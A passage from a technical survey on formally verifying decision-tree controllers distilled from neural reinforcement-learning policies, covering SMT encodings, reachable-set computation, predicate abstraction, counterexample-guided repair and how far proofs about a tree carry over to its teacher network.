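OMDT and dtControl need a manageable list of states, so they can't handle simulated robots with many joints. Imitation works on these robots but can produce huge trees, as it did for Bastani and colleagues on half-cheetah. It also isn't clearly better than training trees directly, since the directly trained π-PRL trees outscored VIPER's imitation trees on five of eight tasks, including half-cheetah, in Orfanos and Lelis's comparison.

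A teacher is therefore most useful when a good network already exists and either training the tree directly fails or the model is too large to optimise over. With a small finite model, a teacher is usually unnecessary unless the network will remain the controller and the tree is meant to provide evidence about it. In that case, a tree trained independently may behave quite differently from the network.

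## Checking a tree controller with constraint solvers

A safety proof about a tree works the same way whether the tree came from imitation, exact conversion or direct training. If the leaves hold constants or linear functions, and the system's dynamics are piecewise linear, one can write "the controller fails" as a formula with numeric variables. A solver then either finds values that satisfy the formula or shows that none exist.

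### Writing the closed loop as a formula

This example uses only the pole from the cart-pole task, with its angle θ in radians and its angular velocity ω. In a linear approximation with rounded coefficients, a push to the right lowers ω by 0.29 in one step, a push to the left raises it by 0.29, and gravity adds 0.32θ to it. The controller is again the two-leaf tree that pushes right if ω is above zero and left otherwise.

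To find out whether the pole can lean more than 12 degrees (0.209 radians) within two steps, give each step its own copy of the variables:

```
start:    −0.05 ≤ θ₀ ≤ 0.05  and  −0.05 ≤ ω₀ ≤ 0.05

step 1:   θ₁ = θ₀ + 0.02ω₀
          if ω₀ > 0  then  ω₁ = ω₀ + 0.32θ₀ − 0.29
          if ω₀ ≤ 0  then  ω₁ = ω₀ + 0.32θ₀ + 0.29

step 2:   θ₂ = θ₁ + 0.02ω₁
          if ω₁ > 0  then  ω₂ = ω₁ + 0.32θ₁ − 0.29
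          if ω₁ ≤ 0  then  ω₂ = ω₁ + 0.32θ₁ + 0.29

failure:  |θ₁| > 0.209  or  |θ₂| > 0.209
```

All the lines have to hold at once. Each leaf has one if-then line, or implication, at each step. The last line negates the property to prove, so a solution would be a start state from which the controller fails, together with the path to the failure. If there is no solution, the property holds for every start state in the box.

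This formula has no solution, because the lean never exceeds about 0.056 in two steps. If the limit were 0.055, a solver could return the counterexample θ₀ = 0.05, ω₀ = 0, θ₁ = 0.05, ω₁ = 0.306, θ₂ = 0.0561. In this counterexample, the pole starts at rest, leaning to the right, but the tree tests only ω, so it pushes left and tilts the pole further.

An SMT solver such as Z3 assigns true or false to each test and checks whether any values of the variables satisfy that assignment. If none do, it records the conflict so it can skip other assignments that contain it. Each time step adds the same amount to the formula, but for a tree with two leaves it doubles the number of possible leaf sequences. If the dynamics are also piecewise, as with a bouncing ball, the formula needs a separate implication for each combination of leaf and piece.

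The implications must be joined by "and". Bastani and colleagues write "or", which must be a slip. An implication is true whenever its condition is false, so with "or" the formula would not restrict the next state at all.

### A paddle that never misses

Bastani and colleagues used this method on a simplified version of Pong because they had no equations for the Atari game. A ball bounces without friction around a screen 30 units wide and 20 high, while the controller moves a paddle 8 units long along the bottom. The game ends if the paddle misses the ball. The state consists of five numbers, two for the ball's position, two for its velocity and one for the paddle's position.

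The goal was to prove that the controller never loses, however long the game lasts. A formula can cover only a fixed number of steps, so the proof uses a property that can be applied repeatedly: if the ball is in the upper half of the screen, it will be back there within 40 steps. A missed ball never comes back, so if this property holds for every state with the ball in the upper half, the controller never misses once the ball has been there.

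The proof assumes that the ball's vertical speed is at least 1 unit per step and that a bounce reverses its vertical direction without slowing it, so the ball needs at most 40 steps to travel 20 units down and 20 up. To simplify the formula, the researchers considered only balls that start on their way down and checked that each one ends up moving upwards.

The neural teacher and the 31-node tree that VIPER extracted from it both had a perfect score of 250 in testing. But Z3 found that the tree can still lose when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, because the paddle can oscillate and miss it.

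Bastani and colleagues studied this counterexample and found a region of states where the tree's action was clearly bad. They added a test at the root that chooses a safer action there, and Z3 then proved that the tree never loses. Making the paddle one unit longer also worked, although that changes the game, not the controller. Each check took less than five seconds. The neural network did not fail on this counterexample, but the researchers could not tell whether it would fail on others.

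### Ten steps of cart-pole

The proof for the three-node cart-pole tree has no such repeating pattern. Bastani and colleagues first stated a property with no time limit, then restricted it to ten steps.

Ten steps is a weak test because, with the standard constants, a controller that always pushes the same way drops an upright pole on the ninth step. The proof therefore rules out little more than controllers that fail almost at once. König and colleagues checked three high-scoring VIPER trees, including the one with 12 known bad start states. All three passed for ten steps, but the team found failures before step 200 in that tree and one other.

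The proof's linear approximation of the dynamics is a smaller problem. At 12 degrees, θ and sin θ still differ by less than 1%, though the proof does not bound the error. Bastani and colleagues suggest improving the proof by enclosing the true dynamics between piecewise-linear upper and lower bounds, and by finding an invariant as they did for Pong.

### Robustness, one leaf at a time

For a given state, the robustness check finds the largest ε such that the tree's action stays the same whenever every variable stays within ε of its current value.

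The tests on the path to a leaf describe the region of states that reach it. For each leaf with a different action, a linear program finds the nearest point in that region, measuring distance by the largest change in any single variable. The smallest of these distances, ε, is the smallest change in the state that changes the tree's action. Suppose a tree pushes left only if θ is at most 0.1 and ω is at most 0, and the current state is θ = 0.12 and ω = 0.03. To reach the "left" leaf, θ has to fall by 0.02 and ω by 0.03, so ε is 0.03. Subtraction is enough to find the distance when each test compares one variable with a constant, but tests on weighted sums of variables need a linear program.

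The work grows roughly with the size of the tree, whereas a network has no such short list of regions to check. In 2018, Bastani and colleagues compared verification times for the two on five random states from Atari Pong. The 769-node tree took just under three seconds per state, with ε between 0.5 and 2.8. Reluplex, the network verifier, took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds on four of the states and reached the one-hour limit on the fifth.

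The researchers compared the tree with a separately trained network rather than with the tree's teacher, because the teacher read pixels and the tree read seven numbers. The search with Reluplex located the network's ε only to within 0.1, compared with 0.00001 for the tree.

These 2018 timings are a poor guide to how long it would take to check a small control network today. Marabou has replaced Reluplex, and newer tools such as α,β-CROWN first enclose the network's output between linear bounds, then, where the bounds are too loose, split the problem into cases. Marzari and colleagues describe checking single decisions as the most mature part of the field, though the worst-case checking time is still exponential in the size of the network.

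### Proving that the pole comes to rest

A Lyapunov function V, the artificial energy used in stability proofs, also identifies the region that a proof covers. For example, suppose a system's single variable x changes at the rate −x + x³. With V = x², the rate of change of V is 2x(−x + x³) = −2x²(1 − x²). This is negative whenever x is between −1 and 1 but not zero, so the system settles to zero from anywhere in that interval. Beyond it, the cubic term dominates and x moves away from zero.

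The first cart-pole tree that Bastani and colleagues tried earned the full reward but was not stable. The reward only requires the pole to stay up, so a controller can earn it while rocking the pole back and forth indefinitely. A controller with only two fixed pushes can't do much better, because it can't apply zero force once the pole is upright.

They therefore changed the teacher and the form of the tree. The new teacher was an iterative linear quadratic regulator, a classical method that repeatedly linearises the model and calculates the forces that minimise a quadratic cost. The new tree again had three nodes, but each leaf held a linear formula for the force. It also earned the full reward.

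The proof covers only the leaf that contains the target. Substituting that leaf's formula into the equations of motion gives a single smooth system, which Bastani and colleagues approximate by polynomials of degree five. They then use sum-of-squares optimisation to look for a quadratic V in the four state variables. The technique shows that a polynomial is never negative by rewriting it as a sum of squares, as in x² − 2xy + 2y² = (x − y)² + y². Finding such a sum is a convex optimisation problem, which standard software can solve.

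The calculation first chooses V so that it decreases under a linear approximation of the system. It then finds the largest ρ for which V still decreases, under the degree-five polynomials, in every state where V is at most ρ. This took 3.9 seconds. The resulting region contains the box of states in which all four variables are within 0.03 of zero. Cart-pole's start states extend to 0.05 in each variable, so this box covers only about 13% of their volume.

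The proof also has a gap where it extends the result from one leaf to the whole tree. It takes the region found for the leaf's formula and keeps the part inside the leaf. A path that starts there could still cross into the other leaf before it settles, and a different formula would then control the cart. To close the gap, ρ has to be small enough that every state with V at most ρ lies inside the leaf. Whether the result for the box of 0.03 would still hold depends on where the tree's only threshold is.

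For comparison, Bastani and colleagues ran a method that checks the Lyapunov conditions by exhaustive search. After more than ten minutes, it had verified a region with about 10⁻¹⁵ of the volume. There is now an alternative to exhaustive search, which they believed at the time was the only way to prove a neural policy stable. Marzari and colleagues cite recent work that trains a second network as the Lyapunov function and verifies that it meets the conditions, though this again requires the computation of verifying a network.

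### Safety with no limit on the number of steps

The Pong proof covers endless play because its authors spotted a suitable pattern. Policy predicate abstraction automates part of this search. Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann (2022) introduced it for neural policies in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, and Jain, Cascioli and colleagues (2024) adapted it to trees in *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*. It works as follows:

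1. Choose some yes-or-no statements about the state, such as "the truck is to the left of the package". Group together all states that give the same answers. There are finitely many groups, even if there are infinitely many states.
2. Draw an arrow from group A to group B if the policy can move the system from at least one state in A to a state in B.
3. If no path of arrows leads from a start state's group to one with an unsafe state, the policy is safe for any number of steps, because every real run follows the arrows.
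4. If there is such a path, check whether a real run can follow it. If so, the policy is unsafe. If not, add statements that break the path and start again.

False paths arise because the arrow into a group and the arrow out of it may belong to different states. Adding statements splits the group and separates those states. This may take many rounds, and with infinitely many states it may never finish.

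A solver checks whether each possible arrow exists. Each check covers only one step, so the formula doesn't grow with the length of the run. Jain and colleagues verify ensembles, in which several trees each add to the score of every action and the controller takes the action with the highest total. Their solver, Veritas, is designed for such ensembles. It starts with a large box of inputs and narrows it until the box overlaps only one leaf in each tree.

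Veritas accepts limits on single variables, but the rules of a planning problem often link variables, as in y − x = 3. Jain and colleagues turn such rules into additional trees. For each pair of whole numbers that breaks the rule, such as x = 1 and y = 3, they add a tree that lowers the score of the action in question so much that the action can't win. Veritas therefore never returns that pair as a solution. The number of added trees is exponential in the number of variables that a rule links, but most rules link only a few. For real-valued variables, the added trees penalise whole boxes bounded by the ensemble's own thresholds, because the ensemble gives the same output for every state within such a box.

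The experiments covered stacking blocks, delivering packages, storing aircraft parts at Airbus and steering a wheeled robot away from walls. Each ensemble had between 5 and 30 trees and imitated a neural teacher, usually with close to 100% agreement. Verifying the ensembles was nearly always faster than verifying the networks. In several cases, Jain and colleagues proved an ensemble safe, sometimes within seconds, while the same method timed out after 12 hours on the ensemble's teacher. Veritas was also at least ten times faster than Z3 and the optimiser Gurobi, except on the smallest block-stacking problems, where Gurobi was about as fast.

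One of the robot's neural teachers could drive it into a wall. The tree ensembles that imitated this network were safe because they turned at the last step, where the network drove on. Jain and colleagues call this a coincidence, since nothing in the training rewarded it. The safety property proved for the trees is therefore false for their teacher.

When a system has finitely many states, an exact search can beat abstraction. Schubert and Höller (2026), in *Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search*, compute the states reached at each step and store them in a binary decision diagram, a graph that represents a very large set compactly. On 30 of the same policies, all with whole-number variables, the best version of their method reached a verdict on 27 and predicate abstraction on 26. It was also much faster on some policies, taking 12 seconds instead of 2,118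 on one for stacking six blocks and 2 seconds instead of 1,075 on an unsafe delivery policy.

Under both methods, a policy is unsafe if any run can fail, however unlikely the failure. In *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann extend the abstraction to systems where the probability of failure matters.

### Formula neural networks

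Predicate abstraction needs only a solver that can check single steps of the policy, so it also works for policies that are neither trees nor ordinary networks. *Formula Neural Networks as Action Policies in Safety-Critical Planning* (Putrich, Bauerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) tries it on one such type. A formula neural network first turns the state into yes-or-no features. Each hidden unit then combines some of these into a formula with "and" or "or", and a final layer scores each action by adding the weights of the formulas that are true.

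They trained these policies to imitate neural teachers on 26 planning problems, either by copying the teacher's chosen action or by copying its scores for all the actions. Z3 answered the solver questions for the formula networks and Marabou those for the teachers, with a limit of 24 hours per policy:

| Policy | Proved safe | Found unsafe | Out of time | Runs that reach the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
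| Neural teachers | 4 | 1 | 21 | 83% |
| Formula networks, copying actions | 1 | 11 | 14 | 82% |
| Formula networks, copying scores | 4 | 12 | 10 | 57% |

The formula networks got more verdicts than their teachers, but most of the additional ones were "unsafe". Test runs exposed failures in 18 of the 21 teachers whose verification ran out of time, so the extra "unsafe" verdicts don't show that the teachers were safer. Verification sped up most clearly for two policies that copied scores and were proved safe. One took 35 seconds to verify, compared with 1,523 for its teacher, and the other took 43 seconds, compared with 22,528.

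The comparison somewhat favours the formula networks, because Putrich and colleagues trained them with six combinations of size and learning rate for each problem and reported a policy that was proved safe if there was one. Each teacher had only one attempt. The results also depend heavily on the features. The table shows policies whose features come from the conditions in the planning model, such as x = y + 1. With a separate feature for every value of every variable, the average formula grew from 6 conditions to 47 for policies that copied actions, and from 8 to 65 for those that copied scores. The number of policies that ran out of time rose from 14 to 19 for those that copied actions, and from 10 to 21 for those that copied scores.

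In these experiments, "safe" means only that the policy never enters a failure state before reaching the goal. A policy that circles forever also counts as safe, so the share of runs that reach the goal has to be measured separately.

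## Computing the states a tree-controlled system can reach

Faster solvers would decide some of the cases that timed out, but no method can decide every case, even when the controller is a decision tree and each step only adds the action to the state. Schilling, Lukina and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time*. Non-linear dynamics make verification undecidable whatever the controller is, but in these simpler systems the tree alone makes it undecidable.

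### Trees that run programs

The proof turns a computer program into a tree. The program has two counters, and each line adds one to a counter, subtracts one from one, jumps to another line if a counter is zero, or stops. These programs can compute anything an ordinary computer can, so no algorithm can decide for every one of them whether it stops.

The matching control system has three state variables: the two counters and the current line number p. The tree first tests p to find the current line. If line 3 is "jump to line 7 if the first counter is zero", the branch for that line then tests the first counter, adding 4 to p if it is zero and 1 otherwise. A stop instruction on line k subtracts k from p, and nothing else can bring p to zero. The system therefore reaches p = 0 exactly when the program stops. If p = 0 counts as unsafe, a method that could verify every tree could also decide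 whether any given program stops, which is impossible.

With a limit on the number of steps, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory. Such problems probably take exponential time in the worst case. Polynomial memory is enough because an algorithm can guess a start state and simulate the system from there, storing only the current state and the number of steps so far. By a standard theorem, a systematic search can replace the guessing and still use only polynomial memory.

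To show that the problem is as hard as any other in this class, Schilling and colleagues build a tree that simulates a Turing machine with a tape of limited length. Each tape cell has its own state variable, and two more variables hold the machine's internal state and head position. The tree branches on the internal state, the head position and the symbol under the head, and the leaf it reaches makes the corresponding change. Their example has three internal states, three positions and four symbols, so the tree has 36 leaves.

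Such a machine can run for exponentially many steps, and the hardness proof requires a step limit that large, so it has little bearing on 200 steps of cart-pole. At that length, the practical obstacle is still the number of leaf sequences a verifier may have to follow.

### Propagating sets of states

An SMT solver receives all the steps at once, in one large formula. Reachability analysis computes the set of possible states one step at a time, so it also finds how long the system provably stays safe and which states cause the first failure. König and colleagues need both for VESPA, whose verifier works like this:

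1. Split the current set along the tree's thresholds, so that all the states in each piece receive the same action.
2. Apply the dynamics to each piece under its action, and enclose the result in a simple shape.
3. Discard duplicates, and any piece that lies inside another one produced by the same action.
4. Check whether any remaining piece extends into the unsafe region. If none does, go back to step 1.

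If the property is that the system reaches a goal, a piece drops out once it lies entirely inside the goal. The property holds if no pieces are left at the last step.

Discarding pieces in step 3 loses no states, because a larger piece still covers them. VESPA never replaces two neighbouring pieces with one box around both. That could save more memory, but the box would usually contain states that were in neither piece.

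### Boxes and zonotopes

The simple shape can be a box or a zonotope. A zonotope has a centre and a list of vectors called generators, and contains every point reached by starting at the centre and adding each generator multiplied by some number between −1 and 1. With two generators in the plane, it is a parallelogram. *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis* (Althoff, Frehse and Girard, 2021) compares how shapes behave under common operations. A box cut parallel to its sides is still a box, but a linear map usually tilts it, so the result is no longer a box. Zonotopes remain zonotopes under linear maps, but usually not after a cut.

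The linear pole model and two-leaf tree from the previous section show both effects. Each step adds 0.02ω to θ and 0.32θ to ω, and each push changes ω by 0.29. The tree pushes right in the half of the start box where θ is between −0.05 and 0.05 and ω is between 0 and 0.05.

After the push to the right, the smallest box around the possible states has θ between −0.05 and 0.051 and ω between −0.306 and −0.224. The possible states form a parallelogram that fills only 60% of this box, and the rest is corners that the system can't reach. All the states now have negative ω, so the tree pushes left. After that push, the smallest box has θ between −0.056 and 0.047 and ω between −0.032 and 0.082, and the possible states fill 42% of it.

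These boxes have the correct outer limits, so their empty corners cause no problem until the next cut, at ω = 0. The box's lower piece then includes states where the pole leans right, with θ as high as 0.047, although in every real state with ω at or below zero it leans left, with θ below −0.005. From here on, the verifier also has to follow a large group of states that don't occur.

A zonotope avoids this error. In (θ, ω) coordinates, the same half of the start box has centre (0, 0.025) and generators (0.05, 0) and (0, 0.025). Applying the dynamics to the centre, and only their linear part to the generators, gives the exact parallelogram after two steps. Its centre is about (−0.005, 0.025) and its generators are (0.050, 0.032) and (0.001, 0.025).

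*Set operations and order reductions for constrained zonotopes* (Raghuraman and Koeln, 2020) gives a quick test for whether a zonotope crosses a threshold. Here the centre is 0.025 above the threshold ω = 0, and the generators can move a point down from the centre by up to 0.032 + 0.025 = 0.057, so the threshold cuts the parallelogram.

The part below the threshold is a triangle. A zonotope is symmetric about its centre, so it can't represent a triangle exactly, and the verifier has to enclose the triangle in a larger zonotope. Any zonotope around a triangle has at least twice the triangle's area, and three different parallelograms achieve this minimum, one for each pair of sides. Ghorbal, Goubault and Putot (2010) point out in *A Logical Product Approach to Zonotope Intersection* that there is no best zonotope in such cases.

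Raghuraman and Koeln also show how to describe the cut exactly with a constrained zonotope, an existing extension of zonotopes, by adding one generator and one equation. But each further cut makes the description longer, and checking whether the set crosses a threshold requires solving linear programs instead of adding up a few numbers.

The better shape depends on the system. König and colleagues use boxes for cart-pole, where the policies often switch between left and right and so cut the set often. They use zonotopes for a mountain car with continuous force, where position and velocity depend strongly on each other. To keep the zonotopes manageable, they allow at most 24 generators and replace the smallest ones with a box when there are more.

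### Safety between the control steps

A physical system keeps moving between decisions, so a verifier that checks its state only at decision times can miss violations. For example, a quadrotor could leave its permitted corridor after one decision and return before the next.

Schilling and colleagues therefore describe the system by differential equations. The tree reads the state at fixed intervals, every 0.02 seconds on cart-pole, and its action stays constant until the next reading. For each interval, the algorithm does the following:

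1. Pass the current set down the tree. At each test, compare the smallest box around the set with the threshold. If the whole box is on one side, follow that branch. Otherwise, cut the box in two and follow both.
2. For each resulting piece, compute a Taylor model of the motion under the chosen action. This is a polynomial in time and the starting state, plus an interval that is guaranteed to cover the error.
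3. Evaluate the Taylor model over the whole interval, which encloses every state the system passes through, and compare this set with the unsafe region.
4. Evaluate it again at the end of the interval to get the set for the next decision.

A Taylor model follows non-linear motion more closely than a box or a zonotope because its polynomial can bend. Most of the error comes from the cuts, where the algorithm replaces the curved set with a box. The algorithm can skip a cut if all the leaves that the set reaches have the same action.

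The method can also prove safety for unlimited time. After a cut, the algorithm checks whether the new box lies inside the sets it has already explored. If so, the box cannot lead to any new states, and the algorithm ends that branch of the search. If every branch ends this way, the explored states include everything the system can ever reach.

The trees in the experiments all imitate neural policies. VIPER produced most of them, and the researchers then removed redundant nodes by hand. The quadrotor tree came from behaviour cloning on just 500 state-action pairs. The table gives the average verification times over ten runs on a laptop:

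| System | Nodes in tree | What the proof covers | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | 177 | It stays in the corridor and reaches the end within 30 control periods | 84 s |
| Cart-pole | 5 | The pole's angle never exceeds 0.06 radians, for unlimited time | 15 s |
| Acrobot, first tree | 7 | A two-link arm swings its free end up to the goal height | 101 s |
| Acrobot, second tree | 9 | The same | 113 s |
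| Mountain car | 9 | The car reaches the hilltop within 132 steps | 7 s |

Elsewhere the paper gives longer times for three of the systems, including 6.5 minutes for the quadrotor. That is still faster than an earlier proof about the quadrotor's neural teacher, for which the verifier had to divide the start states into 16 parts and took between 10 and 59 minutes on each. The tree's proof covered all the start states at once. The two proofs used different software, written years apart, so the tree may not be the only reason for the difference.

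A general tool for systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switches did much worse than the specialised algorithm on the same trees. On cart-pole, it handled four of the 25 control periods in 22 seconds and got stuck at the first cut, in the fifth period. It considered every possible switch between actions, whereas the specialised algorithm follows only the branches that the current set reaches, often just one.

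The cart-pole proof shows that the pole stays up, but it puts no limit on how far the cart travels, which the standard task also restricts. The tree pushes left if θ is at most −0.014 or ω is at most −0.201, and right otherwise, so its output doesn't depend on the cart's position or speed. The search closes only for the pole's angle and angular velocity. This is enough for the proof because the cart's position and speed don't affect the pole in this model.

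Some start regions are also small. The acrobot's start region consists of a single point and a patch 0.001 radians wide, and the mountain car's covers 30% of the usual range of positions. In a preliminary attempt, Schilling and colleagues couldn't verify a cart-pole controller that starts with the pole hanging down. In their experience, the size of the tree matters less than how often the reachable set straddles a threshold.

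### High returns without a proof

VESPA checks the full cart-pole property, including the cart's position, from the whole standard start box. König and colleagues used VESPA to test whether a high return is a good sign of safety. They extracted 21 VIPER trees with 2 to 128 leaves and trained 32 trees with SYMPOL, which needs no teacher. From each group they picked three trees with an average return of at least 490 out of 500.

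Bastani and colleagues' proof covered ten steps, and all six trees passed a check of that length. The verifier proved none of them safe for 200 steps, and for one tree its proof reached only step 27. Ranking the trees by return gave a different order from ranking them by how many steps the verifier could prove safe.

Simulation confirmed that two of the six trees can fail: the VIPER tree of depth 10 and a VIPER tree of depth 3. The depth-10 tree fails from 12 of 100 million random start states, so a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure would require about 25 million test episodes. The other four trees, including all three SYMPOL trees, have no known failures and may be safe. For some of them, the verifier ran out of memory before it produced a result.

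Simulation found failures in 20 of the 21 VIPER trees. The exception was the third of the high-return trees. Most of the others had lower returns, so their failures are less surprising.

The cart-pole reward counts only safe steps. In tasks where the reward also measures speed or comfort, the return would presumably be an even weaker guide to safety.

### Retraining from the failures

Bastani and colleagues repaired their Pong tree by hand and left automatic repair as an open problem. VESPA automates it by using the verifier's counterexamples as training material:

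1. Verify the tree until a box first leaves the safe set.
2. Take the unsafe part of each such box and trace it back, using the recorded actions and the dynamics in reverse. On cart-pole, VESPA goes back ten steps.
3. Continue training the tree. Half the episodes start in the traced-back regions and half in the normal start region.
4. Verify the new tree. Keep it if it is safe for at least as many steps as the old one, and otherwise retrain the old one with a different random seed.
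5. Repeat until the tree is proved safe or the permitted number of rounds is used up.

Tracing back is necessary because the tree can't learn how to save a pole that has already leaned too far. Ordinary training would reach most of these states only by chance. Training also includes normal episodes so that the tree can still handle common situations.

Each traced-back region is equally likely to supply a start state, regardless of size. Training uses PPO, as in SYMPOL, with a new critic because the old one learned from a different mix of states. An episode that starts halfway through the 200 steps runs only for the remaining 100. On cart-pole, the first unsafe state also incurs a 100-point penalty.

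To measure what the counterexamples contribute, König and colleagues also ran the same loop with normal start states only. That version still verifies every new tree and rejects the worse ones. The table compares the two after at most 11 rounds on cart-pole and five on the mountain car:

| | Before | With counterexamples | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole: mean steps proved safe | 63.8 | at least 92.7 | at least 85.2 |
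| Cart-pole: mean return | 496 | 423 | 477 |
| Mountain car: runs proved safe | 0 of 60 | 53 of 60 | 46 of 60 |
| Mountain car: mean return | 84 | 92 | 92 |

Counterexamples mainly speed up the repair. On cart-pole, the mean reached 85.1 steps after two rounds with counterexamples, compared with ten rounds without them. After three rounds, the run with counterexamples was ahead in 26 of 48 matched pairs and behind in five. On the mountain car, when both versions succeeded, repair took an average of 2.2 rounds with counterexamples and 2.7 without.

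Much of the improvement, though, came from extra training and the rule for rejecting worse trees rather than from counterexamples. As far as one can tell from lower bounds, these two changes account for about 21 of the 29 additional steps on cart-pole. They also produced most of the safe mountain-car policies.

The 48 cart-pole runs come from only 12 trained policies, each in a pruned and an unpruned version that choose the same actions. The researchers left out 13 training seeds because the verifier ran out of memory before finding a violation, so the starting mean of 63.8 covers only policies that failed early enough for the verifier to find the violation.

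Training with counterexamples lowers the return on cart-pole, which is a real drawback. König and colleagues suggest that this happens because training episodes stop at 200 steps while the return counts up to 500, so the tree may learn to survive for 200 steps and fall later. But the version without counterexamples had the same cut-off and its return fell only to 477, so practising recovery from bad states probably also made some trees worse in ordinary ones. The median return with counterexamples was still 492, so the large losses were limited to a minority of the trees.

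### Memory limits and false alarms

No cart-pole run ended with a proof for all 200 steps. In 40 of the 48 runs with counterexamples, the verifier ran out of memory, even on a data-centre GPU. The verifier splits a box in two whenever the box straddles a threshold, and the cart-pole policies cause this constantly by alternating between left and right. Repairing a tree makes the problem worse, because the verifier no longer stops at an early failure and must also store the boxes for later steps.

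The results are lower bounds because a tree whose verification ran out of memory at step 95 might be safe for 96 steps or forever. If both versions of a run end this way, nobody can tell which tree is safer, so by the last round, 32 of the 48 pairs were tied or impossible to rank. The mean of 92.7 steps, at 0.02 seconds each, is less than two seconds of balancing.

The mountain car was easier because its start states differ only in position. König and colleagues cut the range of positions into 16,384 slices and verified each separately. The states in such a thin slice usually stay on the same side of each of the tree's thresholds, so the set of reachable states rarely splits. Cutting each of cart-pole's four variables as finely would produce about 7 × 10¹⁶ start boxes.

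A "safe" verdict from VESPA is a proof about the simulator's equations, and it accounts for rounding errors because the verifier rounds every bound outwards. An "unsafe" verdict means only that some box crossed the limit. The part that crossed may contain only states that the real system never enters, like the empty corners in the pole example.

False alarms were rare on the mountain car. In a test with coarser slices, the verifier couldn't prove 2,737 slices safe, and simulation found a real failure in 98.6% of them.

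The evidence on cart-pole is less clear. König and colleagues compared each new box with the smallest box around the true result, and the typical excess was at most 0.02% of the width. This measurement ignores empty space inside the smallest box, such as in its corners. In the pole example, the excess would be zero even though 40% of the box is empty after one step. They also took the part of the start box that led to the first violation and divided it into 16 smaller boxes. In 16 of 21 cases, all the smaller boxes stayed safe past the step where the original box had failed, so those first violations were false alarms at that step.

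The repair stays sound despite false alarms because the verifier checks the new tree, and a start state that never occurs in practice can still be useful for training. But false alarms affect how to interpret the step counts, because a tree that switches actions less often has tighter boxes and can pass more steps without being any safer. Some of the rise from 63.8 to 92.7 may therefore come from trees that are easier to verify.

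## What a proof about the distilled controller says about the network

If the network remains the controller, a proof about a tree converted exactly from the network still applies to the network. If the tree or program was trained to imitate the network, the proof's implications for the network depend on how much the two controllers differ, and the common measures of that difference support very different conclusions.

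### Three measures of fidelity

The most common measure of agreement between the two policies is the share of visited states in which they choose the same action. It is easy to compute, because it only requires running one policy and checking which action the other would take in each state. But it counts harmless and fatal mistakes equally. In Bastani and colleagues' corridor example, the worthless policy "always left" agrees with the teacher far more often than the good policy does, and its agreement approaches 100% as the corridor gets longer.

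Another measure is the difference in return. Harmless disagreements don't affect it, but two policies can earn the same return while acting quite differently. The balancing tree in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* kept its pole up in every test episode. Its teacher network varies the torque smoothly, while the tree switches rapidly between a few fixed levels. The claim that the torque never jumps could therefore be true of the network but false of the tree.

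The strictest measure is the largest difference between the two actions anywhere in a region of states, including states that neither policy reached in testing. For a network N, a program P and a region R, this is

δ = max |N(s) − P(s)| over all s in R.

Agreement between the distilled controller and the network on visited states can be used to bound the network's failure probability, and δ can be used in a proof that covers every start state. Knowing only that the two controllers earn equal returns is not enough for either result.

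### Safe programs with unsafe teachers

Zhu and colleagues found that a program can be safe when its network is not. They proved programs safe for 15 systems and also ran each system's network 1,000 times on its own. The networks for eight of the systems failed at least once, with 60 failures on a pendulum, 47 on cart-pole and 371 on an oscillator with 18 variables.

Their training method makes this more likely. It rewards a program for staying close to the network but adds a large penalty for every unsafe state, so the program scores higher if it departs from the network where copying it would lead to failure. This makes the program a better controller but makes its proof weaker evidence about the network. A program and its network can also differ by chance, as when the tree ensembles of Jain and colleagues avoided a wall that their neural teacher drove into.

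A distilled tree can also fail where the network does not. Bastani and colleagues' Pong tree misses the ball from one start state, but the network did not fail from that state, so the fault came from the imitation. When a tree has a counterexample, one simulation can show whether the network fails from the same start state. There is no equally quick way to check whether a proof about the tree also holds for the network.

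### Counting disagreements

Suppose the tree and the network start in the same state, and the simulator uses the same random numbers for both. They pass through identical states until they first choose different actions. If the network fails in an episode, then either the tree fails in that episode too, or the two policies disagreed at some step. Therefore

P(network fails) ≤ P(tree fails) + P(at least one disagreement).

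The probability of at least one disagreement is no greater than the expected number of disagreements. In an episode of H steps, this number is Hε, where ε is the average share of steps on which the policies disagree. This gives

P(network fails) ≤ P(tree fails) + Hε.

Farooq and Iqbal state this bound for their drone policies. It follows from the same reasoning that Ross and colleagues use to bound the mistakes of a cloned policy.

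The bound holds only if ε is measured on states from complete episodes controlled by one of the two policies, with start states drawn from the distribution that the safety claim covers. Either policy will do, because the two visit the same states until they first disagree. Data from a DAgger run is unsuitable because it mixes states from many half-trained students. VIPER's reweighted training set and points spread evenly over the state space are also unsuitable, because neither policy visits states in those proportions.

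With H = 200 and Farooq and Iqbal's ε of 0.021, the term added to the failure probability is 4.2. A probability can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative, as they acknowledge. If disagreements were independent, 98.6% of episodes would contain at least one, so the argument from identical runs would apply to almost none of them. Adding at most one percentage point to the failure probability requires an ε of at most 0.01/200 = 0.00005, or one disagreement in 20,000 decisions. Their most faithful trees, at depth 20, disagree with the networks 340 times as often as that.

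The formula also assumes a single policy. Farooq and Iqbal use one tree per drone, and a disagreement by any drone makes the two runs diverge. If ε is the disagreement rate for one drone, the formula for a team of five becomes 5Hε, which is 21.

Most disagreements probably do no harm, so a sharper calculation would weigh each one by the risk it adds. Bastani and colleagues prove an identity for returns that does this. Let the reward be −1 for a failure, which ends the episode, and zero otherwise, so that the expected return is minus the failure probability. The tree's failure probability minus the network's then equals the expected total, along the tree's own path, of the extra risk from taking the tree's action instead of the network's, assuming that the network takes over afterwards. Harmless disagreements add nothing to this total. But computing it requires knowing how likely the network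 is to fail from each state, which is what we are trying to find out.

Another drawback of measuring ε by sampling is that it takes as many episodes as testing the network directly for failures. If 299 episodes contain no disagreement, we can say with 95% confidence that at most 1% of episodes contain one, but the same number of episodes without a failure would show, with the same confidence, that the network fails in at most 1% of them. Counting disagreements is therefore mainly useful when failures are hard to observe in testing, or when one measurement has to serve for many properties.

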